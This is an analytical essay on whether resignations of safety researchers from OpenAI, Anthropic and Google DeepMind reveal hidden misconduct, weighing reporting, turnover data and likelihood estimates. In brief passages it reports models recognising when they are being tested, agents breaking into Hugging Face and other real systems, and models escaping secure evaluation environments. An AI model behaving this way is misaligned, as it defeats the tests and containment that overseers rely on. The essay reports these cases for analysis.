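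Outsiders could not have guessed this incident from Kokotajlo's profile sentence. He had written about how OpenAI would behave around the time of AGI, but the incident involved another company and a model well short of AGI, and it took place in the year he joined. Part of the story was already public. In February 2023, Semafor quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Someone who had read both the article and Kokotajlo's sentence would still have had no reason to connect them.

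At most, a reader could have guessed the general kind of problem. People who doubt that a company will behave responsibly when the stakes are high have often seen it ignore a rule when the stakes were lower. But many other incidents would have fitted that guess equally well, including some that never happened.

### Brundage's later criticism

Brundage and OpenAI were polite about each other when he left. A company spokesperson told Meyer that OpenAI was excited to learn from Brundage's work. Five months later, Brundage publicly criticized the company.

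In March 2025 OpenAI published a document about its approach to safety. The company described its 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 as an example of an older way of thinking. It wrote that it had then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it had treated its systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for. It now expected steady progress, in which people learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

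Brundage had worked on the GPT-2 release, and he objected on X that OpenAI was rewriting its history. The company had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and he considered this fully consistent with its current approach. He accepted that publishing the whole model at once would probably have been fine in hindsight, but argued that this did not make the caution excessive given what people knew in 2019. He also thought the document seemed to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger from anyone worried about a new system before anyone acted, and he called that mentality very dangerous for advanced AI.

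This criticism is specific enough for outsiders to check. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model that November, and the reasons it gave at the time are public. Brundage needed no confidential information to make the criticism, which shows that a former employee can sometimes give details without breaking a contract.

He can't have been holding this complaint back when he wrote his exit post in October 2024, because OpenAI had not yet written the document. He may have been holding back the worry behind it. In the post he warned that AI companies cut corners on safety by default, but added that he wasn't talking specifically about OpenAI. By March he was willing to name the company. He no longer worked there or had to show drafts to colleagues.

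His views could also have changed as he watched OpenAI from outside, or the company could have changed after he left. Some differences were visible earlier. Obsolete noted in its account of his departure that he had broken with Altman by arguing for cooperation with China on AI safety, because he thought a "zero-sum mentality" would encourage corner-cutting. Most likely, the exit post was somewhat gentler than his opinions and OpenAI also did something new that he objected to. To separate the two, outsiders would need to know what he thought in October 2024. The advice he gave the board might show this, but that list of gaps has not become public.

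Another of Brundage's complaints, that the limits on his publications were too much, fits better with what a colleague had said. Two months before, Kokotajlo had told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage was milder, but both men described the same kind of restriction.

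### Which conclusion the later facts support

In the table, "confirmed" means that colleagues, documents or the company concerned supported the claim.

| Claim and date | What came out later | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024: he disagreed with the leadership over core priorities | He had complained to Murati about computing power, and Altman and Brockman described different priorities | Confirmed |
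| Leike, May 2024: his team was sometimes short of computing power | Six sources in May 2024 and four in April 2026 described a large shortfall | Confirmed by colleagues; OpenAI disputes that it saved better hardware for profitable work |
| Leike, May 2024: safety took a backseat to products | He tied the phrase to no particular event | Never specified |
| Kokotajlo, April 2024: he lost confidence in OpenAI | In June and August 2024 he described a request to Altman and the change of directors | Reasons specified; the conversation with Altman is unconfirmed |
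| Kokotajlo, June 2024: Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then admitted it | Disputed, then confirmed |
| Brundage, October 2024: publication limits had become too much | Kokotajlo had described similar restrictions in August 2024 | Partly confirmed |
| Brundage, October 2024: substantial gaps in readiness remained | The list he gave the board has not become public | Never specified |

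Later facts most often supported the conclusion that the person who resigned disagreed with the company. This was true of all three men, though Brundage's disagreement was the mildest. The New Yorker reported another example from early 2024. When Altman told staff that safety teams had been "looped in" on a plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips, Leike messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved it.

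There is good evidence for two broken commitments. OpenAI very probably failed to give the Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and Microsoft tested a model without the review the two companies had agreed on. A careful reader would not have been confident of either at the time of the resignations. They could reasonably have suspected the first, because Leike had mentioned a shortage and the promise was public, but they could not have guessed the second.

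Nothing these three men later disclosed shows that any of them resigned after seeing a dangerous AI system. Kokotajlo's disclosure about the Indian chatbot comes closest, since testers did report problems with it, but he complained about the missing review and didn't say that the model could have caused serious harm.

### Leavers who stopped talking

Outsiders can check what Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage said because they kept talking, or because reporters kept investigating their complaints. Others left OpenAI and said little or nothing, most prominently Sutskever. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in thezvi's June article, his non-disparagement agreement was mutual, so OpenAI's general release of former staff did not cover it.

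Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the evaluator METR, gave other reasons for keeping quiet. She wrote that labs have informal power over their critics. They can be less willing to collaborate on research, for example, or make life harder for the critics' friends inside. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. Someone who feels these pressures may publish one vague sentence and never add to it, so outsiders cannot check whether it was accurate.

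This can distort the results in either direction. Suppose 100 people publish vague complaints, and 40 of them know of a broken commitment. If half of those 40 keep talking but only a tenth of the other 60 do, outsiders can check 20 complaints from the first group and 6 from the second. They will find a broken commitment in 77% of those cases, although the true figure for all 100 is 40%. But the people who know of broken commitments may also have the most to fear from a lawsuit. If only a tenth of them keep talking, compared with 30% of the others, outsiders will find a broken commitment in 4 of 22 cases, or 18%.

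Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and three people from one company can't settle it. News coverage is also biased, because a story about a safety team that received all its computing power would attract few readers. Even former staff who talk don't always know enough to help. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety work there was so divided up that they could "never really tell what we had promised".

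### When a vague claim fits everything

Much evidence since 2024 has appeared to support Leike's sentence about shiny products. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4o, days before he resigned, testers compressed their safety evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to Sun Journal. Aschenbrenner said that he had warned the board about poor security and that OpenAI fired him partly for doing so. In April 2025 Obsolete cited a report that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, and added that the company had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous and that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

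Each of these could be described as safety taking a backseat, but Leike can't have been referring to the events of 2025, which happened after he left. He could have been referring to the GPT-4o tests or Aschenbrenner's firing, and thezvi thought it highly plausible that the firing was a major factor in Leike's decision to leave. Leike did not mention either in his thread.

If a claim is vague enough, some later event will seem to match it almost regardless of whether it was true. Suppose that a large AI company has 20 safety-related events a year that reach the news, and that each has a 10% chance of looking like a case of products coming before safety. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one will match within a year is 88%. At 30% per event, it is more than 99.9%. If the claim were precise enough that each event had only a 1% chance of matching, the chance of at least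 one match would be 18%, so a match would be much stronger evidence for the claim.

To avoid being misled, readers can ask whether a later fact existed when the author wrote, whether the author was in a position to know it, and what evidence would have counted against the original claim. Leike's complaint about computing power does well on all three. The shortage came before his thread, he ran the team, and OpenAI could have refuted him by publishing records showing that the team got what it asked for. By contrast, it is hard to think of any record that would have refuted his sentence about shiny products.

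## Does a dramatic resignation mean the person saw something?

The departures of Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage give little support to the natural assumption that when someone gives up a well-paid job to warn of a catastrophe, something happened just before they left. But some of their reasons took months or years to come out. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a better test because he answered journalists' questions the next day.

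### Coxon's thread and his interviews

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improving superintelligence would be AI far more capable than people that develops its own successors without human help.

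He wrote, in passages that Nolan quotes, that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that the researcher did not call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, and he objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

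In the widely quoted parts of the thread, Coxon doesn't identify an incident, a model or a particular decision. Most of his claims were about the future. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". One claim concerned something outsiders couldn't observe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers, none of whom he named, tried to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he heard the same people "express fear privately".

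The next day he told Axios why he feared that Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he had not seen it do so: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he also said on CNN that current AI was not a threat to civilisation, but that he was terrified by how fast it was improving.

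In the interview, Coxon described a fear about what competition would lead companies to do. But Axios ended its article by describing him as one of several people who had seen AI's peak capabilities up close and were warning that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it". A reader who skipped to that line would think he had witnessed something terrible.

Coxon had certainly seen some things that worried him. He told Axios that models recognising when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. He also mentioned the summer's cyber incidents, which included the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He told Wired that such incidents had helped spur him to speak out, though he stressed that the problem was broader (Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts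 see a familiar fight*).

The Hugging Face break-in contributed to Coxon's decision, but the public already knew about it. By his own account, he had left OpenAI before it happened, and he may have learned of it much as everyone else did.

His denial that he had seen Anthropic compromise safety is fairly narrow. It covers only shortcuts taken to outlast competitors, at a company where he had worked for four months. He gave Axios no similar assurance about OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years.

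Some critics thought he had been at Anthropic for even less time. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply appears in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), was surprised at such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Either way, a short stay makes him less likely to have come across a rare incident, but also less able to say that none had occurred.

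### Leaving two months before his shares vested

The timing is the best reason to suspect a hidden event. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, and he left after four. The company was preparing to go public, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. If his worries had been growing slowly, he could have waited another two months. Someone who leaves that close to a large payment might have just learned something they couldn't accept.

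But Coxon's beliefs are enough to explain why he left in a hurry. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself very soon will think two months matter. In November he told students that those with technical skills had about a year left to contribute at frontier labs. Leaving early also made him a more credible critic. Many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, and he could reply that he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

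He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, which would hurt both companies, so money seems an unlikely motive. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but he may have done it because of what he expected to happen rather than something he had seen.

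TMZ reported that he first planned simply to quit, then changed his mind because he wanted his resignation to be useful. Had he left quietly, he would have known the same things about Anthropic. He also seems to have prepared the publicity. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared. This is an ordinary arrangement with a newspaper, as paddo says, and it doesn't make him insincere. But the drama reflects how he chose to leave, so outsiders can't judge what he knew from it.

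### Why so many people read it

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared its reach with earlier resignation posts. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million views, and Sharma's roughly a million in its first 48 hours. Leike and Sharma both led safety teams, while Coxon didn't work on safety, so audience size is a poor guide to how much an author could have seen.

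Lichtenberg suggested that the political climate had changed. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and many were ready to hear bad news about AI companies. He also described the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they encounter it, so they repeat it, and others then encounter it more often. This can happen with both true and false claims.

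In paddo's view, Coxon's post spread because people still working at the labs agreed with it. Like the other explanations, this one doesn't depend on a hidden event. The times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) suggest that the first prominent endorsement came less than an hour and a half after the thread began.

A resignation can be recorded as an incident. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, with an AI-generated summary. Someone who later searches the monitor for problems at Anthropic will find this entry about a resignation.

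### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

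Current employees very rarely support a resignation like this in public. In paddo's view, their support turned Coxon's resignation into "a disclosure". But the employees mostly disclosed their own opinions, and they supported some of his claims much more than others.

| What Coxon wrote | What current staff replied | How far this supports him |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks agreed; Anna Wang of Anthropic called it a common sentiment among her peers | Strongly |
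| Executives are more frightened in private than they sound in public | Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned | Partly; he did not compare private remarks with public ones |
| Anthropic races because it doesn't trust others to be careful | Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors | Largely |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" | Hubinger did not endorse this |
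| A temporary ban on improving models may be necessary | Two safety staff at OpenAI thought the labs should slow down | Partly; slowing down need not involve a ban |

Benton's phrase could cover any of these. The fourth row matters most for anyone looking for misconduct, and the replies are weakest there. Hubinger did make one serious admission about the company, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one. Some people would call it irresponsible to keep building without such a plan. Hubinger drew a different conclusion from Coxon on much the same facts, evidently thinking he could do more good by staying.

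The replies did not reveal a secret incident either. Marks cited models from several developers that had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments", but the companies had already announced those incidents. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that it would be reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does. Early access does make someone a better witness to what a model can do, but these warnings were mainly forecasts about models that nobody has built yet, and early access adds less weight to those.

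People outside Anthropic also held such views. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. Most of those researchers had presumably never seen an unreleased model from a frontier lab.

Colleagues who agree are also not independent witnesses, because they have read the same arguments and talked to each other every day. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) dismissed the extinction claim as "absolutely preposterous" and suggested that Coxon had absorbed it from the people around him. Hamiel's tone is mocking, but staff at one company can make each other more worried than the evidence justifies.

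The senior staff Marks mentioned may worry more because they know more. It's also possible that the most worried people joined first, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that would present itself as more safety-minded.

### Amodei's response

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave CNN an interview on 13 September. According to paddo, he said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, published the same day, he said, "We need to slow down."

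Amodei shared most of Coxon's fears while defending how he runs his company, so having those fears doesn't show that the company has done something wrong. His response also helps identify what the two disagreed about. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and thought that a private company should not be making these choices. In an essay published the day before the interview, Amodei had argued for pacing development without halting training or technical progress.

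But Amodei risked little by agreeing. A company accused of recklessness may find it easier to discuss how dangerous AI is than whether its own conduct is responsible. When CBS asked Anthropic for a statement, the company said it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, but outsiders can't infer much from that either.

People can also accept the same facts and still disagree about how alarming they are. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company blamed its operations more than the models. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been "security incidents", and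 suggested that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start. Coxon and Dinaburg could agree on every detail of the break-ins and still differ on whether they were a reason to resign.

### Coxon two months later

On 9 November Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford University. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that he sounded harsher than before. Coxon said that the labs, as financial entities, "want to go as fast as possible" and give only "lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave in large numbers.

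In September he had written that people at Anthropic raced because they sincerely believed nobody else would be responsible, but in November he emphasised money and doubted the companies' sincerity. Both accusations could be true, but they differ, and in Grayson's report he cited no new event to explain the change. He may have been unimpressed by what the companies had done since he left.

Coxon also complained that he was "still shouting into the wind". Someone who feels ignored has a strong reason to produce their best evidence, but after two months of interviews and public attention, he still wasn't pointing to a particular incident that Anthropic had concealed. He probably had none that he felt free to share. He may have had one that he didn't, though what he told Axios makes that less likely in Anthropic's case.

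### Sharma's letter and what others added

When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026, he wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril". The passage, as quoted in Futurism, continues "And not just from AI, or bioweapons". He was worried about "a whole series of interconnected crises", and thought that people's wisdom would have to grow as fast as their power to affect the world. The first phrase is the best-known part of the letter. When it is quoted alone and attributed to the head of a team that protected AI systems from misuse, it sounds like a warning about something he had found at work.

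Someone could write that after reading the newspapers for a week. In a different passage of the letter, he criticized Anthropic over the pressures its staff faced, but he did not describe those pressures.

Journalists and bloggers linked Sharma's resignation to his words about peril. Lichtenberg quoted only those words from the letter and listed the resignation among "safety-motivated" exits and statements from frontier labs. paddo said Leike, Sharma and Coxon had issued the "same warning". But Leike had complained about one company's priorities, Coxon said AI might kill everyone within a few years, and Sharma wrote about the state of the world in general. Futurism added that Sharma had resigned after Anthropic released its Claude Cowork model, which had helped set off a fall in the stock market, but the passages it quoted from his letter don't mention the model or the market.

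If Sharma was only saying goodbye to colleagues, as he later explained, the lack of detail is less surprising, because his readers already knew what went on at Anthropic. But they may also have recognised a reference to a particular dispute in a sentence that looks empty to outsiders, so the vagueness doesn't show that he saw nothing.

Outsiders therefore understand Sharma's reasons less well than those of the other four main authors. His letter is weak evidence of a hidden event, and his later explanation does little to rule one out.

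### A named decision and a narrower kind of distrust

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week as Sharma. She objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, which anyone could confirm by reading the company's announcements or using the product. People could disagree about whether advertising would harm users, but they knew what she was objecting to.

Sharma may have had something comparable to name. Hitzig could be specific because OpenAI had made its decision public. If she had resigned over an advertising plan that the company was still discussing in private, a confidentiality agreement could have barred her from mentioning it, and she might have written only that OpenAI was losing sight of its users' interests.

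Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI in November 2024, gives a different reason for caution. In a LessWrong comment that appears to be his, he says he left partly because he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but not because of its safety policies. A person can think a company's safety rules are reasonable and still doubt that its leaders are honest or will follow those rules when doing so becomes expensive. Yet readers who learn that a safety-minded researcher has lost trust in a company's management will probably assume that the company was handling safety badly.

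### Gradual reasons and public events

Kokotajlo and Coxon both described concerns that had built up over time, and Leike wrote of a long disagreement that reached a breaking point. People evidently often leave because of a judgement they formed gradually, even when the resignation is sudden. A person may be 40% sure they should quit in January and 60% sure in June, and their colleagues will notice nothing until they resign.

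When a particular event did contribute to a resignation, the public usually knew about it already. The removal of three OpenAI directors influenced Kokotajlo, the break-in at Hugging Face influenced Coxon, and the arrival of advertising influenced Hitzig. So before imagining a secret, readers can check whether what happened at the company in the preceding months would be enough to make a worried employee leave.

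That pattern may be partly an illusion, because former employees can safely mention only public events. Someone who left because of one shocking test result might say only that they had gradually lost confidence.

People can also know about a hidden incident without leaving because of it. Kokotajlo knew of Microsoft's unapproved test in India, but he said he resigned because OpenAI had failed to change direction. Departing staff probably often know of troubling things that the public doesn't, as would people leaving most large organisations. Those things are much less often the reason they leave, at least among the people who have explained their resignations.

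There are very few such people. Even if 45% of all resignations involved a hidden incident, a random sample of five would have about a one-in-twenty chance of including none. These cases also aren't a random sample, because they come from people who attracted attention and mostly kept talking.

New information can also appear long after an author seems to have explained everything. According to Grayson, Coxon said at Stanford that people at the Constellation Institute, an AI safety research centre, and people who wrote the AI 2027 forecast had privately discussed whether an Anthropic-led coup against the US government would benefit the world. In Grayson's account, Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of planning one. Coxon's claim is second-hand and about unnamed people, and he had not given it as a reason for resigning.

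## Do many departures show more than one?

Few people have explained their resignations in detail, so critics of the labs often point to how many have left. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 of them remained.

### Kokotajlo's count

The group consisted of people trying to make sure that a future AGI would not cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control. It did not include staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. The percentage who left depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. If 60 people had qualified and the same 14 had left, the loss would have been 23% instead of 47%.

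Goldman named eight of those who had left, including OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, and noted that they had followed Sutskever and Leike. But the article doesn't list all 30, so outsiders can't repeat the count. Kokotajlo had left in April and presumably learned about some later events from friends at the company. He said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to other OpenAI teams where they could do similar work. It isn't clear how he classified anyone whose new job was only partly about AGI.

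An OpenAI spokesperson gave much the same general reply as the company's reply to the open letter in June, and didn't dispute the number or offer another. As with the computing power, OpenAI was free to publish the correct figure, so the lack of a correction makes Kokotajlo's estimate a little more credible.

### How unusual would 14 departures be?

Suppose each of 30 people has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, regardless of what the others do. On average, 4.5 will leave each year. The number will be between two and seven in nearly nine years out of ten. The chance that 14 or more will leave in a year is about 1 in 26,000, and Kokotajlo's 14 seem to have left in about eight months.

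The 15% is only illustrative, but some real figures exist. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated what share of each company's new employees were still there two years later. Zeki Data, a British data company, compared how many researchers and engineers the labs hired with how many they lost, and Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

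| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly turnover | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The third column assumes that people are equally likely to leave in their first and second years. At OpenAI's 18% turnover, you would expect five or six of the 30 to leave in a year, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 3,000. Turnover would have to be about 30% for 14 departures to be within two standard deviations of the average.

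SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. The data covered all kinds of employees, so it can't show whether safety staff leave more often than other staff. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, so some of their two-year periods overlapped with the 2024 departures. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at OpenAI and Anthropic was still hard to assess because both companies were so small and new.

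Zeki's ratio is even harder to interpret, because it depends on hiring. If a lab with 100 researchers and a lab with 1,000 each hire 57 and lose 10, they have the same ratio, although the first is losing people ten times as fast. Combining the ratio with Zeki's growth figures gives a rough departure rate. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year. If it started a year with 100 such people and made 5.7 hires for every departure, it would gain 4.7 people per departure, so about 21 must have left. That is close to SignalFire's 18%, although the growth rate and the ratio cover different periods. Zeki also left out managers and executives, so its figures may miss people in jobs like Leike's.

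People also tend to notice the team that has lost the most staff. If 20 teams of 30 people each average 15% annual turnover, there is a 43% chance that at least one will lose nine or more people in a year, even though the chance for any one team is under 3%. A reporter could write an alarming story about that team even though nothing unusual had happened. This can't explain a team losing 14 people, which would be very unlikely even among hundreds of such teams.

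### Why people leave together

Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not "a coordinated thing" and that people were "sort of individually giving up". But people who decide individually can still be reacting to the same event, in which case the calculation above doesn't apply.

Suppose that in nine years out of ten each of the 30 has an 11% chance of leaving, but in the tenth year something raises everyone's chance to 50%. Average turnover is still 15%, but the team now loses 14 or more people in about one year out of 14, instead of one in 26,000. A loss that large is therefore good evidence that the departures had a common cause, but that cause could be misconduct, a reorganisation or a well-funded rival.

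OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024 and reorganised its safety work again in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president. When a company breaks up a team, all its members have to decide at the same time whether they want the new jobs on offer.

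Staff also follow colleagues they admire. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him. In January 2026, Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines, a startup run by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. Within days, there were reports that at least two more researchers were leaving (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) says that one major departure can prompt others.

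Financial incentives can also cause departures to cluster. People who joined in the same hiring wave will reach their vesting dates together, and staff at a private company may wait for a chance to sell shares before they resign. In its report on Coxon, Axios contrasted him with researchers, "particularly from Google", who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. People lose less money by leaving at that point, so outsiders can infer little from the date about how alarmed someone was.

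### Reasons that only sound alike

Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in late 2024, after working closely with Brundage on policy for more than three years. She told colleagues that he had gone, the AGI Readiness team no longer existed, and she couldn't see where else in the company she could continue her research. The loss of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture also unsettled her. Her resignation was therefore partly a result of earlier ones, so treating it as fully independent evidence would partly count Brundage's twice.

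Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches, left OpenAI at around the same time and announced his departure in January 2025. He called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Adler thought that even a lab that wanted to be careful would be under pressure to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up.

Campbell asked colleagues to consider that current safety methods might not be good enough for much more powerful systems, and Adler wrote that no lab had solved alignment. Their complaints are less alike than they sound, because Campbell could no longer find a place for her work at one company, while Adler would have had much the same fear at any frontier lab. Adler later became more specific about OpenAI. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that he had accused the company of quietly dropping a promise to test versions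 of its models that had extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering.

The Google DeepMind departures of 2026 are just as mixed. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who both worked on AGI safety there, announced in September that they had resigned. Kanchwala (2026) summarised their posts in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Chughtai thought that AI's abilities were improving faster than anyone's understanding of how to align it, and he wanted companies to slow down together. His main example was the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents, not Google's. Engels said he had enjoyed his job, but he worried that AI systems might build more capable successors before anyone knew how to make the process safe.

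Alex Turner left DeepMind over Google's decision to sign a military contract he considered unethical. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his failed campaign to prevent it. Business Today (2026) reported that a Google director named Mayrhofer had resigned over the company's military work and that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, had cited a similar reason for leaving.

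| Main complaint | Who made it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AI development is moving too fast to be safe | Adler, Chughtai, Engels | The whole industry |
| The company sells AI for military use | Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch | Google |
| The company's leaders have the wrong priorities or can't be trusted | Leike, Kokotajlo | OpenAI |
| The company no longer has a place for the work | Campbell | OpenAI |

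The table includes different complaints, though a headline could say that almost everyone in it quit over AI safety or ethics. The people in the first row worked at two different companies and agree about where the industry is heading, but that gives no particular reason to think that OpenAI or Google broke a promise. Turner, Mayrhofer and Kirsch all object to a contract that Google signed, which doesn't support the view that AI might soon escape human control.

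Even a departure with no stated safety motive can end up on such a list. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a company. He said that leaving a public company would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A note added to Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), credits Dean with honouring a pledge he made in 2018, but acknowledges that no public information connects his exit to the Pentagon deal. 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Business Insider report, lists eight leaders who left OpenAI's safety teams, including Leike, whose resignation was full of criticism, and Sutskever, who praised the company's progress as he left.

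### Adding up vague statements

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In the earlier example, a vague statement from someone who couldn't give details had a ratio of 1.14 and raised the probability of a hidden incident from 10% to 11%. Suppose ten members of one team write such statements, and all ten would have known about any serious incident. If each wrote independently, the ratios would multiply to nearly 4, and the probability would rise to about 30%. If the first person's resignation prompted the other nine, the probability would stay close to 11%.

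Ten critical statements are much better evidence of widespread disagreement than one, even if a colleague's resignation prompted some of them. A run of departures can therefore show that many researchers distrusted the leadership, but it adds much less evidence that someone saw a dangerous system.

### Silent leavers and people who stay

Many people leave without explaining why. SignalFire's retention figure for Anthropic means that one in five new employees left within two years, but Fortune (2026) noted that the company had largely avoided dramatic public resignations before Coxon's. Most of the others may have left on good terms, or some may have had complaints they couldn't share. In November 2026 The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described staff who wanted permission to speak, so a quiet departure from Google is weak evidence that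 the person was content.

Safety teams sometimes lose people to other jobs within the same company. In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, the team that assesses catastrophic risks, and moved him to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in 2025 to become an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams. Obsolete reported that OpenAI did not publicly announce either change. Both men would count as retained in LinkedIn data, although the safety team had lost its leader twice.

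Those who stay may agree with the critics. More than 600 Google employees publicly asked the company to reject the Pentagon deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. If only Turner, Mayrhofer and Kirsch left over it, a count of resignations would have included about 0.5% of the objectors. Hubinger, who supported Coxon, also shared a leaver's fears but stayed in his job.

Other staff stay because they think the leavers are wrong, and journalists seldom write about them. Their views deserve weight, but departures can make a company look more united than it was. Suppose that 20 of 30 safety staff distrust the leadership. If 12 of those 20 leave, along with two of the other ten, the share who distrust it falls from 67% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. Kokotajlo made a related point to Goldman, warning that the majority view and people's incentives shape what counts as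 reasonable inside a company.

Publicity also makes departures seem closer together than they are. Engels left DeepMind before Coxon's thread appeared, but he didn't post about leaving until about three weeks later, after the thread. To anyone following the news, three researchers would have seemed to resign within days. After several senior researchers left DeepMind that June, mostly for competitors, The Next Web (2026) wrote that such a run "turns individual decisions into a pattern".

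### Could it be ordinary job-hopping?

Researchers with rare skills change employers often, particularly when the field is growing quickly. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research, which could drive away a scientist who had no worries about safety.

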